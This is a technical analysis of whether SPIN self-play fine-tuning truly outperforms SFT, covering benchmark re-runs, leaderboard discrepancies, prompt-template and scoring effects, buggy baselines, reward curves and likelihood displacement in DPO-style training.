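In the original run, the average rose in every iteration, but in five of the six longer re-runs it peaked at iteration 2 and was lower by the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss that becomes constant near the target. That explanation does not hold for the SPIN loss in general, and there are simpler possible explanations.

The re-runs appear to have left out the lower learning rate and higher λ that kept the original run's last steps small. Liao and colleagues give a single peak learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, and neither paper by Wang and colleagues describes a change in either setting. If the re-runs kept the early settings throughout, their late iterations moved the model much further than the original run's did. That difference may explain much of the original run's steady rise.

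The re-runs also trained each iteration only on samples from the latest model, whereas Chen and colleagues' code mixes in samples from the previous one. Alami and colleagues tested whether this matters, using a variant close to SPIN in which the reference model blends 95% of the latest model with 5% of the starting one. With negatives from only the latest model, the average over the original six tests stayed flat across three iterations, at 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69. With negatives from the last two models, it rose from 46.65 to 47.19 and then 47.60.

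At iteration 0 there is no earlier model to sample from, so these two set-ups are the same experiment. Their GSM8K scores still differ by 1.1 points, which gives a rough size for the noise. By iteration 2 the gap is 3.1 points, so the older samples probably did help. In its guide to SPIN, NVIDIA also suggests the lack of older samples as a possible reason its own later iterations brought no improvement.

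Some of the decline may also be chance. The two Mistral-7B runs by Wang and colleagues used the same model, collection and number of demonstrations, and share eight tests. These are the averages over those eight:

| | Start | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE paper | 47.6 | 47.5 | 46.1 | 48.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| T-SPIN paper | 47.6 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 46.4 | 47.5 |

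At iteration 1 the two runs' averages differ by 1.6 points, mostly because the GSM8K score is 32.85 in one and 39.67 in the other. One run scores lowest at iteration 1 and the other at iteration 3. If repeating the experiment can change an average this much, neither a half-point drop between iterations nor SPIN's half-point lead over SFT on Zephyr means much.

The average can also hide larger changes on individual benchmarks. In the T-SPIN paper's Zephyr run, the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 2.76 to 22.88 over the five iterations, while scores on the knowledge tests MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA fell by 3.3, 2.9 and 2.7 points. Without IFEval, the average rises from 42.5 to 44.1 at iteration 2 and then falls back to 42.6. In the SPACE paper's run, however, MMLU fell by only 0.5 points, so the drop in MMLU is not a reliable effect of SPIN.

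### Two results in SPIN's favour

Shen and colleagues applied SPIN to Mistral-7B without SFT first and reached 7.04 on MT-Bench after one iteration. This is higher than the 6.78 that Chen and colleagues reported after three iterations and the 6.64 of Hugging Face's SFT model. Shen and colleagues trained for only 400 updates in batches of 64, enough to cover about half of their 50,000 demonstrations. They used AdamW instead of RMSProp and sampled negatives only from the starting model.

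The fairest SFT baseline for this result is the Mistral-7B model that Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA trained on UltraChat for three epochs elsewhere in the paper. It scored 6.77, which reduces SPIN's lead from 0.40 to 0.27. They treat a difference of 0.11 between two other models as noise on this benchmark, so a lead of 0.27 is encouraging but not conclusive. The SFT run also used far more data and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times SPIN's peak. The result therefore shows that SPIN can replace a standard SFT recipe at the start of training, but it doesn't show that SFT at SPIN's learning rate would have done worse.

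It is still the best result for SPIN outside the original paper, partly because MT-Bench grades free-form answers. The ten-test averages would largely fail to reflect an improvement in how a model converses. SPIN could therefore improve Mistral-7B's replies while hardly changing its scores in the T-SPIN paper.

The other favourable result comes from Liao and colleagues' run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where SPIN beat SFT at every iteration with a quarter of the demonstrations. Its best average was 1.7 points higher. The printed averages from iteration 1 on are 0.1 to 0.2 points above the means of the ten listed scores, but correcting them doesn't change the order. The scores are a little puzzling, since Qwen does better than Zephyr on MMLU (62.16 against 56.44) but worse on the harder version of the same test (24.57 against 29.19).

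If the result holds up, imitation probably doesn't explain all of it. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* cites a GSM8K score of 57.1% for GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT when it wrote the UltraChat demonstrations. Qwen started at 67.84% and reached 74.83% with SPIN. The prompts may have differed, but Qwen seems to have been better at these problems than ChatGPT before training, so imitating ChatGPT more closely should have lowered its score. SFT on the same kind of data also raised the score, to 71.43%, so even here the demonstrations alone produced about half of the gain.

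## How far the result depends on checkpoint, prompt format and scoring

Chen and colleagues released the models from all four iterations of their SPIN run, and Hugging Face's leaderboard has scores for each. The final model still beats its starting model there by about six points, but the gains are on different tests from those in the paper. The GSM8K score rose at every iteration in the paper, but on the leaderboard it drops by almost six points between iterations 0 and 1. The apparent benefit of SPIN therefore depends partly on how the models are prompted and scored.

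### The released models on the leaderboard

The SPIN scores below come from four model pages that the SPIN group published on Hugging Face under the name UCLA-AGI, *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter0*, *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter1*, *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter2* and *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter3*. The starting model's scores come from Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*. The brackets show how far each score is above or below the one in the paper.

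| Test | Starting model | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 57.68 (−2.7) | 63.65 (+0.3) | 65.87 (+0.7) | 66.47 (+0.5) | 66.13 (+0.3) |
| TruthfulQA | 41.71 (−2.0) | 50.48 (+1.3) | 57.39 (+2.2) | 57.75 (+2.8) | 57.89 (+3.0) |
| Winogrande | 76.09 (+1.9) | 77.98 (+5.3) | 76.64 (+4.3) | 76.95 (+3.4) | 76.64 (+2.9) |
| GSM8K | 28.73 (+2.0) | 36.69 (+1.6) | 30.86 (−4.9) | 32.75 (−5.3) | 34.19 (−4.8) |
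| HellaSwag | 80.82 (−2.0) | 84.44 (+0.1) | 85.44 (+0.5) | 85.82 (+0.4) | 85.85 (+0.3) |
| MMLU | 60.31 (−0.6) | 61.01 (+1.0) | 60.95 (+1.6) | 61.48 (+1.6) | 61.51 (+1.5) |
| Average | 57.56 (−0.6) | 62.37 (+1.6) | 62.86 (+0.7) | 63.54 (+0.6) | 63.70 (+0.5) |

In the paper's results, the iteration 1 model solves nine more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems than the iteration 0 model, but on the leaderboard it solves 77 fewer. The leaderboard result improves by 44 problems over the next two iterations, so the final model still solves 33 fewer there than the iteration 0 model.

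The iteration 1 scores are the easiest to trace. UCLA-AGI uploaded the model on 5 January 2024, three days after the paper appeared, and on 4 March a leaderboard bot added the same scores that UCLA-AGI lists on its own version of the page. For iterations 2 and 3, it is harder to confirm that the leaderboard scored exactly the released files, because UCLA-AGI links those scores to leaderboard entries named "test-test" and "test_final" respectively.

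The leaderboard scores weaken the best evidence that fresh negatives help, which was that iteration 1 did better than iteration 0 trained for longer. Iteration 1 adds 0.5 points to the average on the leaderboard, compared with 1.3 in the paper. TruthfulQA rises by 6.9 points, while the mean of the other five tests falls by 0.8. ARC improves by 2.2 points, so the second round of self-play still seems to help, but on fewer tests than in the paper.

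SFT alone can raise the GSM8K score as much as SPIN does here. Hugging Face trained a sister of the starting model, zephyr-7b-sft-qlora, with QLoRA, a memory-saving variant of LoRA. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* reports that this model scores 34.27 on GSM8K, or 452 problems solved, one more than SPIN's final model and 73 more than the starting model. The comparison does not hold the data equal, but it shows how sensitive GSM8K scores are to ordinary details of SFT. On TruthfulQA the sister model scores only 38.88, 19 points below SPIN's final model, so TruthfulQA remains the gain that SFT has not reproduced.

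### A replaced starting model and faulty datasets

Hugging Face replaced the starting model after the SPIN experiments and does not say which version the leaderboard scored. The scores suggest it was the new one. On ARC, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MMLU, all four SPIN models score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper, but the starting model scores lower. A change in scoring alone would probably have moved all five models in the same direction. The six-point gain on the leaderboard may therefore include a difference between two SFT models as well as the effect of SPIN.

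The replacement also makes it easy to repeat the experiment incorrectly. The negatives that Chen and colleagues published came from the old model, but their code loads the current one by default. They advise users on their code page to load a specific version or generate new negatives.

If the two versions were mixed, the negatives would no longer come from the model being trained, so SPIN's first update would no longer correspond to SFT's. In the two-response example, if an older model gave A as often as the demonstrators do, its negatives would cancel the expected push towards A, even though the new model still gives A too rarely.

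On 4 April 2024 Chen and colleagues also announced that the datasets of negatives they had uploaded were incorrect and replaced them, without saying what the error was. Two days later they released training scripts with the exact settings for all four iterations. Until then, users had a general configuration that defaulted to three epochs per iteration, whereas the paper used two. The Zephyr re-runs by Wang and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues date from 2025 and 2026, so the faulty files are unlikely to explain their lower scores.

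On 12 March 2024, a user opened an issue in the code's GitHub repository, hosted by uclaml, about a significant drop in GSM8K performance with the updated SFT checkpoint. The issue about possible reasons for the gains on TruthfulQA and GSM8K had been opened two weeks earlier.

### SPIN's prompt template

Chat software wraps each prompt in a template, fixed text or special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. Chen and colleagues used a plain-text template from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with the heading "Instruction" before the prompt and "Response" before the reply. Their starting model had probably learned a different template, since Hugging Face's Zephyr models normally mark the turns with special tokens for the user and the assistant.

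A mismatch in prompt format can matter a good deal. Raschka explains in *why prompt templates matter* that instruction tuning teaches a model to answer a formatted request, not an instruction in isolation. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, even duplicating special tokens can hurt performance.

If the templates did differ, the model was trained with SFT in one format and then with SPIN in another. Its SFT loss in the new format could still have been high, so the plateau that Chen and colleagues found for SFT may not have applied in that format. SPIN's early updates would have taught the model to answer in the new format, but SFT in that format would have done the same, since the first updates of both methods point in the same direction on average. If the SFT control kept Hugging Face's template, it did not test whether SFT in the new format would have produced the same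 gain.

An unfamiliar format could also have made the negatives worse than the model's usual answers. When asked about the economy of Horsham, the starting model began its reply with "According to the given material", although the prompt contained no material. The model may have learned this phrase from UltraChat, where many prompts do include a text, but an unfamiliar format might also cause such a mistake. If the format was the cause, the first iteration of SPIN would have partly trained the model to avoid faults that a different template would have prevented.

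The benchmarks may also favour the new format. Chen and colleagues scored their models with lm-evaluation-harness, the software behind the leaderboard. Applying a model's chat template is optional, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates*, and Chen and colleagues do not mention doing so. Without the template, the prompts are plain text, which looks more like SPIN's training format than like a chat marked with special tokens. Some of the gain could therefore come from practice with plain-text prompts.

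It is unknown how much of the gain the prompt format explains, but it would be easy to test by running SFT on the same 50,000 demonstrations in each of the two templates. If only the plain-text version raised the scores, the format would account for at least part of self-play's apparent advantage.

### How the tests turn likelihoods into scores

On the five leaderboard tests that supply the answers, the software turns the likelihoods of those answers into a score in one of three ways:

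- MMLU and Winogrande count a question as correct if the right option gets the highest likelihood. On MMLU the options are just the letters A to D.
- ARC and HellaSwag divide each answer's log-likelihood by its length before comparing them, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
- TruthfulQA adds up the probabilities of the true answers and divides the sum by the total for all the listed answers, true and false.

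On GSM8K, the software looks for the final number in the model's written solution and checks it.

Every test except TruthfulQA puts worked examples before the question: 5 for MMLU, Winogrande and GSM8K, 10 for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC. The model therefore continues a list of short exam questions, which has little in common with answering a user in an UltraChat dialogue.

Scores on all five likelihood tests depend only on how probable the listed answers are relative to one another. Suppose the true answers to a TruthfulQA question have a combined probability of 3% and the false ones 7%. The model then scores 0.3. If training cuts the false answers to 3% and leaves the true ones at 3%, the score rises to 0.5. It would stay at 0.5 if training then made every listed answer a thousand times less likely, so the score doesn't measure what the model would write.

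The SPIN loss also depends only on how much more the log-probability of the demonstration rises than that of the model's own response. Making confident false statements less likely could therefore lower the loss and raise the TruthfulQA score without making the demonstrations more likely. The same is true of DPO, which raised the TruthfulQA score by about as much.

On GSM8K the score also depends on whether the software recognises the final answer. A correct solution that ends in an unexpected way can be marked wrong. This may partly explain why the paper's GSM8K scores differ so much from the leaderboard's. On their code page, Chen and colleagues ask users to score models with version 0.4.0 of the software and note that other versions give different scores but the same trend. The leaderboard shows the same trend in its averages but not in its GSM8K scores.

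*Zephyr* uses the leaderboard more modestly, to check that fine-tuning has not damaged the base model's reasoning and truthfulness. *Zephyr* notes that the leaderboard does not directly measure conversational quality.

Loss on the evaluation set measures imitation more directly. Hugging Face reports a loss of 0.9353 for the current version of the starting model, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 39% for each correct next token. UCLA-AGI's pages don't give the loss for the SPIN models, but anyone could calculate it from the released files. Comparing it with the loss of the old version of the starting model would show whether SPIN made real demonstrations more or less likely.

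### How large a difference has to be

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed that controls sampling. On two small sets of competition problems, AIME'24 and AMC'23, each model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds.

Even after averaging over several seeds, one model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Switching evaluation programs left one model's score at 26.6 but lowered another's from 22.2 to 17.7. Leaving out the chat template consistently lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models. Several published improvements also could not be reproduced under a common set-up. For example, the Open-RS models were reported to gain 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning, but Hochlehnert and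 colleagues found no statistically significant gain.

SPIN's scores should be much more stable than this. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, compared with less than 0.1 on GSM8K. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, most models in the same study had a standard deviation below 2 points. Five of the six leaderboard tests also involve no sampling, so rerunning them on the same set-up should give almost identical scores.

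SPIN's results are better judged against the difference between the two scorings of its own models, the paper's and the leaderboard's. Across four models and six tests, individual scores differ by 2.1 points on average and by as much as 5.3, while the six-test averages differ by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Some of this is a shared shift that cancels when comparing models within a single set-up. Winogrande, for instance, is 3 to 5 points higher on the leaderboard for every SPIN model. GSM8K has no shared shift, since the leaderboard score is higher than the paper's at iteration 0 and about 5 points lower afterwards.

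Training adds further variation. UCLA-AGI lists one random seed, 42, for all four iterations, so we can't tell from the released models how much a second run would differ. The total gain of five or six points, with more than ten on TruthfulQA, is too large to attribute to scoring noise. But the last iteration adds only 0.2 points in each set of scores, too little to mean much without repeated runs.

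### Faulty SFT baselines in related work

A method can also look better than it is because its baseline is broken. Several papers had reported that methods blending SFT with reinforcement learning teach mathematical reasoning better than the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to two bugs in the software behind the SFT baselines.

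The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into smaller parts and adds up their gradients before it updates the model. When DeepSpeed kept the optimiser in main memory instead of on the GPU, it gave the optimiser only the gradient of the first part, so the rest of the batch had no effect on the update. The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework, which averaged the loss within each part and then averaged the results. A token in a part with short responses therefore counted for more than a token in a part with long ones.

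Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and then together, training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model three times for each version:

| SFT baseline | Average over six tests |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate implementation, for comparison | 53.8 |

Agreement with the separate implementation is good evidence that they had found the real causes. The blended methods ran on software that does not use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened only the baseline. With a correct SFT stage, the ordinary sequence averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, 3.8 points above the best published blended method.

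Poor settings did as much harm as the bugs. One of the papers used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 128 for its SFT baseline. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced this baseline, it scored 48.3. It scored 53.8 when they raised the learning rate tenfold, halved the batch size and changed the schedule, which cut the new method's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

Errors of this size could produce a gain as large as SPIN's, but the DeepSpeed bug did not affect the original experiments. It entered the code in September 2024, eight months after the SPIN paper, and occurs in a different DeepSpeed mode from the one Chen and colleagues used. It could have affected the 2025 and 2026 re-runs if they used the faulty mode, though it might then have weakened both SPIN and SFT. The averaging bug would distort only the SFT baseline when response lengths are unequal, because SFT averages its loss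 over tokens while SPIN has one loss per pair. There is no evidence that this happened in any of the SPIN comparisons.

The effect of the learning rate is more relevant. Chen and colleagues' SFT control may have used too high a rate, but rerunning it at SPIN's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ might leave it undertrained. In the mathematics experiments, too low a rate lowered SFT's score by several points.

The demonstrations also need to match in length. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* reports that, for the same SFT budget, training only on short examples may give better scores after SFT. SPIN trained on only the first exchange of each dialogue, while the SFT control probably used whole dialogues, so even this choice could have favoured SPIN.

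## What measurements during training show

Log-likelihoods recorded during training are more informative than benchmarks, which can't show whether SPIN brings a model closer to its demonstrations. In two separate experiments, SPIN made the demonstrations less likely than they were before training. If closeness is measured by forward KL, this is evidence against the idea that SPIN beats SFT by getting nearer to the optimum they share.

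### What a reward curve measures

SPIN has to compute log-ratio rewards for its loss, so plotting them costs nothing extra, and their averages have an exact meaning. Write R for the log-ratio reward without the factor λ, y for a demonstration and y′ for a self-generated response:

> E[ R(y) ] = KL(p_data ‖ p_t) − KL(p_data ‖ p_θ)
>
> E[ R(y′) ] = −KL(p_t ‖ p_θ)

The average reward of the demonstrations is positive if the model has moved closer to p_data in forward KL since the iteration began, and negative if it has moved away. The average reward of the self-generated responses is never positive under any training method, because it is the negative of a KL divergence. Even SFT would lower it. A fall in this average therefore doesn't show that training is working, and neither does a widening gap between the two averages.

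In the two-response example, where demonstrators choose A 70% of the time, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations rises from −0.632 to −0.611 as the model's probability of A goes from 60% to 70%. It falls as the probability rises further, and drops below its starting value past about 79%. A negative reward here means the model has overshot 70% by nearly as much as it originally fell short.

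Researchers usually average the rewards over the training demonstrations rather than new ones. This makes the model look better, because training pushes up the likelihood of those responses. A fall in the average reward is therefore stronger evidence than a rise of the same size.

### The demonstrations become less likely

In the SPACE paper, Wang and colleagues plotted the rewards of demonstrations and self-generated responses during iteration 0 of SPIN. Both rewards fell, and the gap between them widened, as the loss is designed to ensure, but only because the self-generated responses lost likelihood faster. The paper interprets the demonstrations' falling reward as a gradual loss of the ability to produce good responses. That goes too far, since the average benchmark score rose slightly in that iteration for both starting models.

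*How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern with other demonstrations. SPIN training started from Zephyr's SFT checkpoint and used only the preferred responses from the UltraFeedback preference dataset as demonstrations. Their reward fell below zero while the gap kept growing.

Their SPIN model still scored 13.6 points higher than their SFT baseline on TruthfulQA and 4.9 points higher on HumanEval, a programming test. It scored only 0.5 points higher on GSM8K and 1.3 points lower on ARC. TruthfulQA is the benchmark on which SFT has not matched SPIN's gain. Closer imitation, as SFT measures it, is a poor explanation for that gain, because this run made the demonstrations less likely.

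Xiao and colleagues suspect that the fall does harm in mathematics and programming, where the demonstration is often the only correct answer. A model trained with a modified loss that kept the demonstrations' reward positive scored 3.2 points higher on GSM8K and 4.9 points higher on HumanEval than one trained with SPIN. This fits their suspicion, but the new loss also differs from SPIN's in other ways.

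SPACE scores the demonstrations and the model's own responses separately. On Mistral-7B, the reward of the demonstrations rose during iteration 0 and then hovered around zero for the next two iterations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a potential optimum and was exploring around it. The average benchmark score still rose by another 1.65 points over those two iterations, so something other than a closer match to the training demonstrations was probably improving it.

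Li and colleagues plotted rewards for Qwen3-4B, a newer model, and found that they were much larger under SPIN than under their own method, which limits them. Large negative rewards on a model's own responses mean that the model has moved far from its starting point. That movement brought little benefit over SFT. After three iterations, SPIN's average over four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of SFT's on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B, with five random seeds for each.

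Since SPIN's first update has the same expected direction as SFT's, the demonstrations should become more likely at first. The decline in their likelihood must come from later updates, or from departures from the theory such as sampling at a low temperature. The decline fits two of the explanations for SPIN's gains and losses, that SPIN exaggerates what sets the demonstrators apart and that it moves probability to unseen responses.

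### Higher rewards but lower likelihoods

In the T-SPIN paper, Wang and colleagues compared rewards with log-likelihoods while training Zephyr. During iteration 1, demonstrations had higher average rewards than self-generated responses but lower average log-likelihoods. In nearly half of the training pairs, the demonstration had the higher reward but the lower log-likelihood.

The two orderings can conflict because SPIN's reward measures only the change in a response's log-likelihood since the start of the iteration. Suppose a demonstration starts with a log-likelihood of −120 and the model's own response with −90, and training lowers them to −125 and −110. The rewards are then −5 and −20, so the demonstration has the much higher reward, but the model is still far more likely to produce its own response.

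A conflict in nearly half the pairs is not in itself evidence of a poor match. If a model matched p_data perfectly, its samples and the demonstrations would come from the same distribution. Their average log-likelihoods would be equal, and the demonstration would be the less likely response in about half of all pairs (ignoring ties). Wang and colleagues treat this conflict as a defect. They favour T-SPIN, which drops the reference model, partly because it keeps demonstrations more likely than self-generated responses throughout training, but a perfectly matched model would not show that lead.

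The change between iterations is more informative. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations was above that of the self-generated responses in iteration 0 but below it in iterations 1 and 2. At the start of an iteration, if the samples come from the model at temperature 1, the gap is

> E[ log p_t(y) ] − E[ log p_t(y′) ] = H(p_t) − H(p_data) − KL(p_data ‖ p_t)

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The entropy of the demonstrations does not change. If the gap was already positive at the start of iteration 0 and negative at the start of iteration 1, the model must have become less varied, moved further from the demonstrations in forward KL, or both.

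Overshooting would have both effects. In the two-response example, the gap is +0.04 when the model gives response A 60% of the time, zero at 70% and −0.26 at 85%. The T-SPIN evidence is weaker than this calculation because the published curves cover each entire iteration and the gap may also reflect differences in response length.

### How both responses can lose probability

An example with three possible responses shows how probability can shift when the loss compares only two of them. The prompt is a yes-or-no question. The demonstration is "No", the model's own response is "Never", and the loss leaves out the third response, "Yes". The model initially gives "No" a probability of 20%, "Never" 70% and "Yes" 10%.

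If the model can adjust each answer's score separately, training on this pair raises the score of "No", lowers the score of "Never" by the same amount, and barely changes the score of "Yes". This is the intended outcome.

A real model computes its scores from shared features, so changing one answer's score also changes the scores of others. As an extreme case, suppose the model can adjust only one number, which is multiplied by each answer's negativity to give its score, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. The model can then make "No" more likely relative to "Never" only by lowering that number, which also makes "Yes" more likely.

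| | No | Never | Yes | SPIN loss on this pair (λ = 1) | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Separate scores, after SPIN | 59% | 30% | 11% | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Single scale, after SFT | 22% | 52% | 26% | 0.51 | 1.50 |
| Single scale, after SPIN | 4% | 2% | 94% | 0.13 | 3.26 |

Both SPIN models in the table have the same loss because they make "No" twice as likely as "Never", but one usually gives the demonstrated answer and the other almost always gives the opposite. SFT on the single scale also starts by moving towards "Yes", but stops when "No" reaches its maximum of 22%. SPIN continues past that point because its loss on the pair keeps falling.

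Drawing more samples would help, since some would be "Yes" and SPIN would penalise them. If demonstrators always answered "No" and the loss weighted every possible sample by its probability, the best model on the scale at λ = 1 would answer "Yes" 66% of the time instead of 94%. The next iteration would then draw mostly "Yes" as its negative and push the model back toward "No", but only after the probability of "Yes" had risen.

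### Likelihood displacement in DPO

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed almost exactly this in DPO, whose loss has the same form as SPIN's. They use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. This is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

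Their simplest experiment removed nearly every complication. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. The researchers trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with SFT on the preferred tokens for one epoch and then with DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts for each pair of tokens. These are the average probabilities of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point:

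| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Before | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, it often went to the opposite answer. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Displacement occurred with a single prompt and one-token responses, so it does not require long responses or conflicts between training examples.

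Razin and colleagues trace the effect to overlap in how the model represents the two responses. For longer responses, they add up the vectors that the model computes before each token, giving s⁺ for the preferred response and s⁻ for the rejected one. Their similarity score is

> CHES = ⟨s⁺, s⁻⟩ − ‖s⁺‖²

where ⟨s⁺, s⁻⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The same arithmetic applies to the single scale above, where "No" is at 1 and "Never" at 2. It gives 1 × 2 − 1² = 1, and this positive value is why training lowers the score of "No".

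To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in similarity. Preferred responses lost more likelihood when the pairs scored higher, and gained likelihood when the pairs scored lowest. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the losses. Pairs in which the rejected response was longer tended to score high, so a SPIN model may be particularly prone to these losses when its responses are longer than the demonstrations.

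A safety experiment shows how harmful displacement can be. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts from chat versions of Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and always labeled a refusal as preferred over an answer that complied. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training was meant only to make them refuse. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores worked better and raised the refusal rates.

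In the same experiment, preferred responses became more likely when the pairs came from a varied set of other models and human labellers had judged them. SPIN may share some of this advantage because its demonstrations also come from outside the model, so early pairs should differ more than two samples from one model do. But rewards fell even in iteration 0, so this difference doesn't fully prevent preferred responses from becoming less likely.

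Later work describes a related "squeezing effect", in which pushing down the probability of one response mainly raises that of the response the model already gives the highest probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives this for a simplified model and uses it to explain odd behaviour in DPO on responses that the current model did not generate. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks low but that still produce a large, noisy downward push. The model has just generated SPIN's negatives when an iteration starts, so they are not easy at first, but they become easy as training goes on, which is a reason to keep iterations short.

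The stronger claim that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred responses does not carry over to SPIN. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the argument for this claim, which is that the expected log-ratio of preferred responses is minus a KL divergence. That holds for responses drawn from the reference model, as SPIN's negatives are, but SPIN's preferred responses are demonstrations drawn from p_data, and their expected log-ratio can be positive.

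### Why a lower likelihood may not be a failure

A model can produce better samples while assigning less probability to the demonstrations. Suppose demonstrators choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and a model produces A 60% of the time, B 30% and gibberish 10%. If training changes this to 90% A, 10% B and no gibberish, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations falls from −0.72 to −0.76. The samples are better because the model no longer produces gibberish, but it now produces B less often than the demonstrators do.

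*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and Locatelli, 2024) offers some experimental support. In DPO and similar methods, the researchers found that raising the likelihood of the better responses did not necessarily improve performance and could even harm it. Higher likelihoods were associated with better memory for factual patterns, while slightly lower ones tended to make outputs more varied and to help on unfamiliar inputs. They also found two signs that the likelihood had risen too far, which anyone training with SPIN could track: falling entropy among the model's most likely next tokens, and a decline in the total probability of those tokens.

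A falling likelihood on training examples could also mean that the model has memorised less. Zephyr had already seen the UltraChat demonstrations during SFT, so SPIN might lower their likelihood by undoing some memorisation, without lowering the likelihood of new demonstrations from the same source. This can't easily explain the result of Xiao and colleagues, because Zephyr's SFT stage used UltraChat and their demonstrations came from UltraFeedback, so the model had not memorised them in the first place.

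The defence based on better samples is therefore stronger than the one based on memorisation. But it replaces the claim that SPIN reaches SFT's optimum more effectively with the claim that SPIN makes a different trade-off on the way to that optimum.

### Tests that would settle the question

Three measurements would go a long way towards showing whether SPIN brings a model nearer to p_data.

Researchers could track the likelihood of held-out demonstrations during SPIN and SFT, using the same starting model and prompt template for both. If the training demonstrations became less likely under SPIN but the held-out ones did not, memorisation would be a good explanation. If both became less likely, SPIN would be moving away from p_data in forward KL.

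Researchers could train a separate classifier to tell demonstrations from fresh samples, then test it on new prompts. If the samples matched the demonstrations, no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy. A drop in accuracy as fine-tuning progressed would suggest that the samples were becoming more like the demonstrations, even if held-out likelihood was also falling. The demonstrations and samples should be similar in length, because otherwise the classifier may learn little more than which source has longer responses.

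**Diversity.** Researchers could sample several responses per prompt and measure how much they differ in wording and meaning. A classifier given one response at a time can miss a loss of variety, because each response can be convincing even if the model gives the same one every time. Ideally, researchers would also compare against several demonstrations per prompt, since a drop in variety is an improvement if the model's responses initially varied more than the demonstrators' do.

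If held-out likelihood rose and classifier accuracy fell, the case for SPIN as a better route to the shared optimum would be strong. If likelihood, classifier accuracy and diversity all fell, SPIN would be settling on a narrow set of convincing responses. If likelihood fell and classifier accuracy rose, the model would be moving away from the demonstrations. None of the SPIN studies discussed so far appears to report any of these three tests, although all three could be run on UCLA-AGI's released models.

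### Rising accuracy with falling diversity

The nearest available evidence on diversity comes from methods other than SPIN. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, studied what they call self-improvement reversal, in which benchmark accuracy rises while other abilities decline. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on problems with known answers, in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. After a first round of SFT on the supplied solutions, each model generated 50 solutions per problem and learned from them in one of three ways:

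- Iterative SFT trained on the model's own correct solutions.
- Iterative DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.
- A combined method alternated between the two.

Accuracy generally rose for the first four or five rounds. With the combined method, for instance, Mistral-7B gained 11 points on GSM8K. Wu and colleagues then gave the problems that Mistral-7B had newly learned to solve to the model from the first round, which solved nearly all of them when allowed up to 64 attempts per problem. The later rounds had mostly taught the model to choose answers that it could already produce. The same may be true of SPIN's fast gains on GSM8K.

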